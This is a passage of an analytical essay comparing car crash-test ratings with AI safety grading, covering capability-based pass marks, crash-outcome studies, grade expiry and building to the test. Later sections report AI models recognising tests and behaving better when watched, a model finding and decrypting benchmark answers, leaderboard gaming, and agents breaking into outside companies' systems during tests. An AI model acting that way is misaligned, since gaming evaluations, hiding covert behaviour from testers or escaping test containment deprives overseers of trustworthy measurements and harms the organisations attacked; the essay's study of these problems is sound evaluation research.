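AI models also change faster than cars. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before their review, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes testing before release as a moving target for this reason, and notes that people agree less about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. The paper still treats aviation and clinical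 research as useful examples.

Car testers have had to change their minds about what to measure, too. Weidinger and colleagues recount that the industry first blamed crashes on drivers and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Attention later moved to seat belts and car design, and Europeans eventually widened the idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. These changes took decades, but an AI rater may have to revise its tests several times in the time IIHS has kept Version I of its safeguard protocol.

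Euro NCAP's method offers a better answer than revision alone. Under its lower-score rule, better driving earns a car nothing extra without better driver engagement. The safety frameworks of AI developers contain a comparable idea, the if-then commitment, such as a promise to add stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices to make biological weapons. A rater could set its pass marks in the same way. It might ask for one hour of resistance from a model that adds nothing to a web search and 100 hours from one that could guide a novice. (Both figures are only examples.)

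This method works only if the rater can measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere, and some detect that they are being tested. One remedy is to leave a margin for error. *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024), a report for TIME, describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave models the best prompts it could find, useful tools and extra training. If a model still fell far short of the dangerous ability, the testers could be fairly confident that it, and even a slightly stronger model, lacked that ability. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, expected that confidence to shrink as models improved.

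If a rater cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it can apply the stricter pass mark. Several developers did this with their own safeguards for new models in 2025. A single pass mark for all models therefore becomes inadequate as models grow more capable, but a rater that ties the mark to capability must also measure it.

### Why a good grade is not an assurance

Some experts doubt that anyone should rely on AI tests, whether or not they resemble car tests. In Henshall's report, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said that "the evals [evaluations] are not ready". Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, warned of "safetywashing", in which companies use immature tests to justify dangerous work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought that testing had distracted people from laws that would make companies liable for damage. Barnes agreed that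 evaluations should not be the only safety work, but argued that it is better for a company to publish a flawed testing plan, which it can improve, than to publish none.

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute said that evaluations could not act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Testers have become much more skilled since then, but this central criticism has lasted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the statement with approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly argues, from experience in safety-critical industries, that testing only what a model does, and not how it works inside, cannot by itself justify a decision where failure would be very serious.

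This criticism defeats any grade that claims to show that an AI system is safe, but it does much less damage to a low grade. Raters can therefore warn people more reliably than they can reassure them. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has shown that it can fail, without needing a theory of deep learning. If the tester tries for a week without success, the result shows only that one team failed in one week.

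A good grade on a narrow test is still useful if readers know how narrow the test is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for reading a narrow test result as evidence of broad safety. The paper recommends that developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would update it for as long as the system runs.

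A rater could prevent much of the confusion by printing the scope beside the grade. For a chatbot, the scope might include the date, the version, the language, the kinds of misuse the testers tried, the hours they spent and what they left out, such as long conversations or emotional dependence. A grade called "resistance to weapons misuse" would be harder to misread than one called "safety".

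## Do good ratings mean less harm?

A rater can state exactly what a test covers without knowing whether good results on it mean less harm. Finding out requires comparing outcomes for people who use well-rated products with outcomes for people who use badly rated ones. Researchers have done this repeatedly for crash tests.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

In the IIHS side test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side of a car at 50 km/h. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund asked whether drivers of cars that do well in this test are more likely to survive real side crashes. They used a federal census of fatal crashes to count the drivers who died in left-side impacts in the United States from 2000 to 2009, then divided that count by an estimate of how many drivers had such crashes. Both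 researchers worked at IIHS, which runs the test, but they published their counts.

| Rating for driver protection | Drivers killed | Drivers in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 | Risk compared with poor, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 | – |

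Good cars may differ from poor ones in other ways, and Teoh and Lund dealt with several of them. They studied only cars with head and torso side airbags as standard, so the table does not merely reflect which cars had airbags. They calculated deaths per crash as well as per car on the road, because features such as electronic stability control may prevent crashes. They also adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the car's type and weight. Drivers aged 65 or over were about twice as likely to die as those aged 30 to 64, and men were about 50 per cent more likely to die than women. The gap between good and poor cars was 76 per cent before these adjustments and 70 per cent after.

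Teoh and Lund could not adjust for drivers' temperament. If reckless drivers tend to own poorly rated cars and crash them harder, the drivers account for some of the 70 per cent difference. Per registered car, good-rated models also had fewer deaths in crashes that the side test does not imitate, including 65 per cent fewer in rear crashes, which suggests that differences between drivers may matter. Teoh and Lund attribute this result to a stronger passenger compartment, which helps in any crash. That is plausible, but it would be surprising if a better side structure accounted for so large a difference in rear crashes, and registration data do not identify the driver.

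Their study also shows how a rater can use crash data to correct its weights. At the time, IIHS gave a car 10 demerits for a poor structure and 20 for a poor result on the dummy's torso. When Teoh and Lund considered all the component grades together, structure was the only one that reliably predicted deaths. Raters could one day use a similar study to correct the demerits for driver-assistance safeguards.

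The measured effect of good ratings is much smaller for a newer IIHS test. Since 2012 the institute has driven cars at 40 mph into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's front, as when a car clips a tree. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11 per cent for acceptable cars and 5 per cent for marginal ones, though the latter could have been chance.

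Part of the reason is that federal databases do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) cites an earlier estimate that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good grades in the older frontal test. If the whole benefit fell within that quarter, the reduction there would be about 48 per cent (12 ÷ 0.25). This is a rough guess, because a stronger front corner may help in other crashes too. Still, a real benefit can look small when researchers can't pick out the crashes a test simulates.

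### Comparing two drivers in the same crash

European researchers have used a different method, which also deals with how violent each crash was. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, took Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars and compared the two drivers:

Relative risk = (both injured + only the driver of the rated car injured) ÷ (both injured + only the other driver injured)

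Among crashes that involved a three-star car, both drivers suffered severe or fatal injuries in 68, only the three-star driver in 59, and only the other driver in 140. The three-star drivers' relative risk was therefore (68 + 59) ÷ (68 + 140), or 0.61. For drivers of two-star cars it was 0.92.

Weight explains part of this difference, since the heavier car in a collision changes speed less. The three-star cars weighed about 190 kilograms more than the two-star ones on average. Lie and Tingvall put the advantage of three- and four-star cars at about 30 per cent, although their own weight-adjusted figures suggest 16 to 26 per cent, depending on the adjustment. They found no clear advantage for minor injuries. They warned that the result does not prove the stars predict safety, particularly for a single model, because makers that take safety seriously would tend to do well in the tests anyway.

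Later data suggest the same. *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, which Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer wrote for Germany's federal road research institute, reviews the evidence. The largest study it describes covers 102,466 Swedish crashes from 1994 to 2018 and found that drivers of five-star cars had a relative risk of death 40 per cent lower than drivers of two-star cars. Bäumer and colleagues objected that the five-star and two-star cars had collided with cars of different weights, so the two groups had different baselines. They also thought the analysis had not made full use of the pairing of cars in each crash, which may have made the stars look less useful than they are.

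The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. One project using British, German and French data found no significant link between a car's early pedestrian rating and how badly it injured the pedestrians it hit. A later German study of 7,576 accidents did find a link. Pedestrians hit by a car that scored 22 points in the pedestrian test were 35 per cent less likely to die than those hit by a car that scored 5. Bäumer and colleagues point out that the crash studies test individual parts of the Euro NCAP assessment, mostly adult protection. Today's star rating combines several parts, so the studies support it less directly than they seem to.

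A grade can also become less informative as cars improve. Only 17 per cent of the cars in the IIHS side test earned a good grade in 2003, but every car did in 2010, so the grade could no longer help a buyer choose. Differences between the cars still mattered. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that 10 centimetres less intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. It also found that other test measurements predicted deaths, even though at least three-quarters of the cars were already within the good range for most of those measurements. A rater can keep this information available by publishing its measurements as well as its grades.

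### Partial automation and crashes

Researchers have studied whether partial automation prevents crashes, which is a different question from whether its safeguards do. According to Automotive Fleet, the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, had no further reduction.

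BMWs and Minis with adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer such claims, and BMW's partial automation brought no further reduction that the researchers could distinguish from chance. However, as CleanTechnica (2024) points out, the claims data do not show whether the driver had the system on or the type of road. If partial automation prevented crashes on motorways, the many claims for low-speed bumps might hide the benefit.

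*Convenience or safety system?* (IIHS, 2024) tries to get around this problem by comparing police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on limited-access roads, where drivers are most likely to use the systems. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates there than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did have lower rates, but they also had lower rates on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch it on. Something else, perhaps the kind of buyer who pays for the system, may therefore explain the difference.

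When IIHS (2024) announced these results, its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. In June 2026 the institute's head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, still said of adaptive cruise control and lane centering that "we don't see a benefit from that type of technology", according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. Harkey's more hopeful remark to WTOP about a possible safety benefit came in July. The two statements are compatible, since Jermakian was describing the data and Harkey may have been describing the technology's potential, but neither is evidence that the systems make driving safer.

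These studies compare cars that have partial automation with cars that don't, and none of them links an IIHS safeguard grade to crashes. The cars date from 2013 to 2019 and are older than the ones IIHS graded. The IIHS ratings page lists no crash rates for the graded systems.

### Sound in principle, untested in practice

Repeating Teoh and Lund's comparison for driver-assistance safeguards would have been impossible with the first 14 systems, because IIHS rated none of them good. It would also take a great many crashes. Suppose that drivers with good safeguards and drivers with poor ones cover the same distance with the assistance on. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, the number of crashes in the poor group must be roughly

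n = 7.84 × (2 − r) ÷ r²

where r is the share of crashes that good safeguards prevent. If r is 0.7, as in the side test, about 21 crashes would be enough. If r is 0.1, the study needs about 1,500. A safeguard that prevents one crash in ten would be well worth having, but it could be on sale for years before anyone could prove that it works.

In the meantime, IIHS relies on the well-established link between looking away and crashing, and on the assumption that a warning makes the driver look back sooner. That depends on how drivers respond over months of ownership, which a test with a professional driver and a foam block can't show. Some drivers may learn to fool the camera, and others may stop noticing the chime.

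Drivers might also find the alerts so tiresome that they switch the assistance off. If Jermakian is right, this would do no harm, since they would lose only a convenience. If the systems have the benefit Harkey described, a strict safeguard could reduce that benefit.

A better study would need data on how far people drive with each system on and how often they crash during those miles. IIHS recently did a similar study of cars with no human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) combined federally required crash reports with mileage data, some of it from the robotaxi company Waymo. When operating without a driver, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

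Even this comparison took a lot of manual work. Companies must report trivial bumps that human drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the written accounts and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22 per cent qualified, including doubtful cases. They concluded that nobody could keep doing this by hand as the number of driverless cars grew. The result applies only to driverless cars, so it does not settle the argument about partial automation.

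### The summer of 2026

Events in July 2026 provided an informal test of AI safety grades. That month, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first on risk assessment. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

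The best risk assessment grade any company got was a C+, and a company can come first with a C+ and still have serious failures. Such failures therefore don't show that the grades were worthless.

The Index also didn't measure what failed. None of its six risk assessment indicators covers whether a company can contain its agents during a test. The closest indicator, on internal monitoring and control, is in the existential safety domain, where both companies got a D+. Someone who had seen that grade would have been less surprised by what happened in July, although no other company got a higher one.

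Companies also differ in their exposure to this kind of accident. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability cannot have an accident during such a test, and it would probably get an F for risk assessment. Capability matters too, as weight does in a collision. The Future of Life Institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them. A weak agent that escaped from a test could do much less damage, so the companies with the best grades may also have the most dangerous accidents.

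Some companies look harder for incidents than others, and some publish more of what they find. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, notices half and publishes them all, while another has 40, notices a tenth and publishes half of those. The public would hear of ten incidents at the first company and two at the second, so the first would look five times as dangerous even though it had half as many incidents.

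This explanation fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself. Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried it out, so the public would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had kept quiet. The explanation is also easy to misuse, because a rater could use it to excuse any failure by any company with a good grade. The events of July are weak evidence against the Index, but the evidence would be stronger if the best-graded companies kept having worse incidents than rivals with similar models and amounts of testing.

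### What would test an AI grade

For a proper test, researchers would need to define an incident before anyone knows which companies will have one. They would then need to count incidents in a way that does not depend on how candid each company is. Victims, insurers and police could report some of them. For escapes during testing, an auditor could search every company's logs in the same way for the same period. The researchers would also need to know how many agents each company ran, for how long and with what access, just as Teoh and Lund needed to know how many drivers had crashed.

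Testing whether good grades mean less harm would require evidence that wasn't used to set the grades. The Index has an indicator for major safety incidents, so a company's grade will partly reflect its past harms. A fair test would compare the grades with harms that occurred after the cutoff for evidence, which was 3 June for the Summer 2026 edition. The attack on Hugging Face would count, but Anthropic's earliest breaches would not, because they happened before that date and the reviewers didn't know about them.

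Nine companies is also a very small sample. If researchers ranked the companies by grade and by later harm, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be about 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Several editions of the Index would help, but each new edition would add less evidence than grades for nine new companies, because a company's practices in one edition resemble its practices in the last.

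Grades for individual products offer many more comparisons, and Lie and Tingvall's method might work for them. In an invented example, investigators examine the computers of convicted fraudsters and find that many put the same request to two chatbots, one with a good grade for fraud and one with a poor grade. Both chatbots helped in 30 cases, only the well-graded one in 10, and only the poorly graded one in 40. The relative risk is (30 + 10) ÷ (30 + 40), or 0.57, so the well-graded chatbot helped 43 per cent less often. Because the same person made both requests, differences between the two companies' customers would not affect the result. The comparison would still miss people who used only one chatbot and people the police never caught.

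A test like this would require cooperation from the police and probably from the companies. Until someone runs one, a grade for AI safeguards has the same limits as a grade for driver monitoring. It may rest on a sensible account of how harm happens, and a buyer may reasonably prefer the product with the better grade, but nobody knows how much harm the difference prevents.

### How long a grade should last

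A grade that was right when the rater gave it can become wrong after a software update. In January 2026, the IIHS ratings page still listed its March 2024 results. Two of them were for Tesla systems running software version 2023.7.10, which predates the December 2023 recall. A Model 3 on the road today almost certainly runs something newer. IIHS prints the version number, so a careful reader can tell that the grade is old, but not whether the current software would do better.

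Euro NCAP handles the age of its ratings more systematically. It prints the test year beside the stars and makes its criteria stricter every three years. When a model's six-year rating runs out, newly built cars of that model become "unrated", while those already sold keep their rating. Euro NCAP advises companies that buy fleets to choose cars tested within the past three years.

The meaning of a star rating depends on the year of the test. Bäumer and colleagues found that the average car tested in 2009 got 4.82 stars and the average car tested in 2019 got 4.65, even though cars had become safer, because the tests had become harder. To compare cars across the decade, they had to recalculate the old results as if Euro NCAP had tested every car under its 2020 rules.

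These arrangements suit a product that changes little after it leaves the factory. Euro NCAP usually re-tests a facelifted car only if the maker has changed its structure or equipment enough to improve the rating, though it may also re-test if the maker removes safety features. AI developers replace their models within months, and they can change a product already in use without telling anyone.

The Index shows how awkward this is for a rater. DeepSeek released a new model after the institute had chosen which companies to include. Anthropic released its new model Fable 5 to the public in June, and within days the American government ordered it suspended on national security grounds. If the Index, which came out in July, had graded individual models, some grades would have been for models that were no longer the companies' latest or were not on sale.

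A rater of AI products could therefore end a grade after certain events, as well as on a set date. Those events should include a new model behind the same product name, a change in the filters, and a change in what the product can do, such as a chatbot gaining access to its users' email. If an outsider publishes an attack that defeats the graded safeguard, or the safeguard fails in a serious incident, the rater should suspend the grade until it has tested again. Grades for products that don't change still need an expiry date. Three months would be a reasonable starting point for a subject like weapons, where the attackers are skilled, and a year might be enough for a chatbot's politeness.

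Companies won't always announce their changes, so the rater should look for them. It could put 500 secret prompts to each product every week. If a product gave bad answers to 2 per cent of such prompts when the rater graded it, about 10 bad answers a week would be normal. Chance alone would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 weeks, so that many would justify a full new test. This check would be cheap, but if the product's failure rate doubled, the rater would have only about an even chance of noticing in any given week. The check would also miss new weaknesses that the prompts don't test.

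Running the full test after every small update would cost too much, and most updates probably make little difference to safety. As a compromise, the rater can run a short test on each new version and mark the old grade as provisional until the results are in. If the short test shows no change, the grade carries over with the new version number beside it. If it does, or if the new model is much more capable, the rater runs the full test and applies the pass mark that fits the new model's capability.

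Company grades need different triggers for review. Releasing a new model has little bearing on whether employees can report danger safely, so it shouldn't void a whistleblowing grade. A rater has reason to review a company's grades before the next edition if the company abandons a commitment to pause development or lets its agents break into another company's computers. The Index's reviewers would normally have to wait until the winter edition to account for the July incidents, but the Future of Life Institute could mark the affected domains as under review in the meantime, as credit-rating agencies do when news casts doubt on a company's rating.

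## Do companies build to the test?

Even an up-to-date grade can mislead people if the company has improved only what the rater measures. Crash tests are an unusually clear example because IIHS later tested the side of the car it had been leaving out.

### The other front seat

IIHS introduced its small overlap test in August 2012. In its older frontal test, 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier, and the main front structure absorbs the impact. In the small overlap test, only 25 per cent hits the barrier, which misses most of that structure, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between the engine and the cabin).

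Even expensive cars did badly at first. Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012) gives results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury models. The Volvo S60 and Acura TL earned a good rating, and the Infiniti G earned an acceptable one. Four were marginal and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4.

Carmakers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Most makers strengthened the passenger compartment, and some added parts that push the car sideways off the barrier. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after such changes and found that the compartment caved in 6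 to 45 centimetres less. In three cases, though, the risk of injury went up. A stiffer car stops more abruptly, a car that glances off the barrier throws the driver sideways, and the makers had not adjusted the belts and airbags enough to compensate.

IIHS had always tested the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's compartment caved in 33 centimetres more than it had on the driver's side, and its door came open. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

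The RAV4 and the Rogue were the only two cars that looked different on each side when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but still caved in much more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material only in front of the driver. A rater who inspected those two cars without crashing them would have missed the difference.

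"One out of seven" overstates how widely automakers neglected the passenger side. The Encore's structure held up almost identically on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS thought that small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. That leaves four of the seven SUVs with a clearly weaker passenger side.

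IIHS also ran its older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that makers also sell many of these models in countries where people drive on the left and testers strike the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran a small overlap test, so makers had no such reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 did well on both sides in the 40 per cent test and badly on one side in the small overlap test. That difference is hard to explain except by which sides testers usually struck.

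Luu, in *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, uses a new test to see how cars do in a crash their makers had not prepared for. He looked at 12 makes and concluded that only Volvo had taken small overlap crashes seriously before 2012, apparently because it was already running such tests. The Acura TL's good rating in the first round of tests suggests this is a little too sweeping. Luu also warns that IIHS often crashes only one copy of a model. It tested the Dodge Dart twice because a camera lost power, and the driver's door opened only in the second test.

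IIHS started with the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver, and many carry no passenger. David Zuby, then its chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix only the driver's side in the short term if that let them improve more models quickly. The two sides also need separate engineering, since the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell.

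A rough calculation supports him. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. If a good passenger-side rating cut passengers' risk by the 12 per cent that Teoh and Monfort found for drivers, and every car on the road had gone from poor to good at once, about 190 fewer passengers would have died each year. The wait actually led to far fewer deaths than that, because new models replace old ones slowly. Still, it lasted five years, and a buyer who saw "good" in 2015 had no way of knowing that the rating applied only to the driver's seat.

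IIHS launched a passenger-side rating in October 2017. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, and IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none had a marginal or poor structure. Mueller thought some makers had been "paying attention" when IIHS said the year before that it might add the test. The earlier group was small SUVs, so the two groups don't make a clean before-and-after comparison. The Forester's marginal rating carried over to the 2018 model.

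### The back seat

The same thing happened more slowly in the back seat. When IIHS began its 40 per cent test in 1995, most vehicles earned a marginal or poor rating. By 2022 every vehicle earned a good one. But the only dummy in the test sat in the driver's seat. Makers fitted the front seats with belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then let out a little webbing to reduce the force on the ribs. By late 2022, fewer than half of new vehicles had these belts in the back. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, a belted person in the back is 46 per cent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front.

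In December 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver in a crash test. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) gives results for 15 small SUVs, all of which were rated good on the old test. On the new test, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor.

Some of the same models have improved since then. IIHS now requires a good rating in the revised test for either of its awards, so the award winners in IIHS (2026) and in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) must all have one. The table compares their current ratings with their 2022 ratings.

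| Small SUV | December 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honda HR-V | Poor | Good |
| Hyundai Tucson | Poor | Good |
| Mazda CX-5 | Poor | Good |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Good |
| Toyota RAV4 | Acceptable | Acceptable (plug-in hybrid marginal) |
| Audi Q3 | Marginal | Poor |

IIHS (2026) results published in October show how narrow a fix can be. The redesigned Nissan Kicks was rated poor when IIHS first tested it. Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and vehicles built after June 2026 are rated good. Potter points out in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS's Updated Crash Test* that two cars with the same name and model year can therefore protect a child in the back quite differently. Audi also changed the rear belts in the Q3, but the lap belt still slipped off the dummy's pelvis.

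Nissan improved its rear seat belts to do better on the test, which also made the car safer for rear passengers. Ford could similarly have raised BlueCruise's grade by fixing only its safety features. Such fixes are a problem only if they take effort away from something more important or improve nothing but the score.

### When a test raises total safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, a strong reward for those duties draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward, or none, sometimes works better.

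A small example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A company puts effort *t* into a feature that a rater tests and effort *u* into one that nobody tests. Its cost is

(t² + u²) ÷ 2 + k × t × u

where *k* is how much work on one feature raises the cost of work on the other, for instance because the same engineers do both. Let *k* be 0.5. Before there is a test, sales and reputation bring the company 3 for each unit of effort on either feature. It adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

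t + 0.5u = 3 and u + 0.5t = 3

The answer is 2 units on each. Then the rater starts publishing grades, and a unit of effort on the tested feature brings in 4.5. Such gains are real. After the S60's good result in 2012, Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, found that 49 per cent of the American Volvo dealers interviewed reported an increase in customers calling. The new conditions are

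t + 0.5u = 4.5 and u + 0.5t = 3

and the company now puts 4 units into the tested feature and 1 into the other. Whether people are safer depends on how much safety a unit of effort buys on each side. The table assumes that a unit on the tested feature buys 1 unit of safety.

| Safety from a unit of untested effort | Total before the test | Total after the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Safer |
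| 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | No change |
| 3 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Less safe |

Each extra unit of effort on the tested feature takes *k* units from the untested one. The test makes people safer when *b* × *k* is less than 1, where *b* is the figure in the left-hand column. When *b* × *k* equals 1, the test shifts effort without making people safer.

For the crash tests, both *b* and *k* look small. Effort on the passenger's side prevents fewer deaths than the same effort on the driver's side, because the passenger seat is often empty, so *b* is below 1. For the back seat, *k* seems close to zero. IIHS (2024) says that the second row has not become less safe, but that the front has improved more. Small overlap redesigns sometimes had a *k* above zero, as the three with higher injury risk show, but on the whole, some seats improved less than others without becoming less safe.

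AI developers may face a higher *k*. Engineers can thicken one pillar of a car without changing the other, but a language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it on one behaviour can change another. For example, models that researchers trained to sound warmer then made more errors.

The example also assumes that effort on a tested feature improves that feature. If the effort improves only the score, the test makes people less safe whenever it takes any effort away from other safety work. Improving only the score is rare in crash testing, because it is hard to protect a dummy's neck without also protecting people's necks, but it is much easier with software.

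### Scores that rise without the skill

Computer companies have long built to the test. Luu describes how Sun, a computer maker, had its compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, in effect rewrite one part of a standard processor test. That part then ran 12 times as fast, which alone raised the processor's overall score by 20 per cent. Some makers of graphics chips wrote software that detected a benchmark and lowered the picture quality while it ran. As Luu says, cheating on a benchmark is much cheaper than improving the product.

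An AI model can gain an unfair advantage on a test without anyone intending it, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the test and its answers. Researchers call such a benchmark contaminated. SWE-bench asks a model to repair real faults in public software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76 per cent on SWE-bench projects and 53 per cent on projects outside the benchmark. Part of the difference may come from how well known the SWE-bench projects are, since a model would be familiar with them anyway. But a score that depends on having read about these projects will overstate how well the model repairs a company's private code.

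A model with web access can also look for the answers during the test. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that the model must look up online. On nine questions, the model came across answers that had leaked onto the web. On two others, it suspected that the question came from a test, worked out which test, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Eleven questions can change the total score by less than one percentage point. The two decryption cases matter more as a warning to anyone who plans to reuse a public test with a more capable model.

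Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that published only that score would seem to have made progress. The error shrinks as a released model collects fresh votes.

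That correction works only if the released model is the one people voted on. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. The released version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it. A rater of safeguards could make the same mistake by testing a version the developer supplies.

These examples all concern ability, which companies advertise. Companies compete less on safeguards, so there may be less cheating on safeguard tests for now. A scorecard that buyers took seriously would give companies more reason to cheat.

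### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can spoil safety tests in particular, because they measure what a model chooses to do. Knowing that it is being tested won't help a model solve an equation beyond its ability, but a model that would otherwise help a fraudster might refuse if it recognises the request as a test.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied how often models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The figure misses cases where the model recognised a test but did not write that down. On the other hand, a model may remark that it is probably being tested without changing its behaviour.

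There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert acts in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests more often.

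The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it always behaves well when it does, then

measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true failure rate

Suppose two models each fail 10 per cent of the time in use but never fail a test they recognise. If the first recognises 2 per cent of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 9.8 per cent. If the second recognises 20.6 per cent, its measured rate will be 7.9 per cent, about a fifth lower, although it is just as dangerous in use. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests, its measured rate would be 1 per cent.

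Cars have also detected tests, but only because engineers programmed them to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. That was fraud, and an investigator could look for the code. When an AI model learns during training to recognise tests, there may be no such code to find, and no one may have decided to deceive the rater.

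### Policies written to score

A company can build to a disclosure-based grade without doing any engineering. The safety frameworks that SaferAI grades are public, so the company that scored lowest in 2025 could have overtaken all its rivals by copying their best paragraphs. It is hard to prove that a company wrote a policy to raise its grade, because a sincere policy would contain the same sentences.

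Copied promises can still be useful. Employees can cite them, journalists can report when a company breaks them, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that expects to be held to its promises will be more careful about which ones it copies.

A company may also write policies that score well without constraining what it does. A rater that rewards measurable thresholds would have to give some credit to a promise to stop a release if the model raised a novice's chance of making a nerve agent from 1 to 90 per cent, even though the company could release a very dangerous model without reaching that threshold. Similarly, a whistleblowing policy can earn points for an anonymous hotline that nobody answers.

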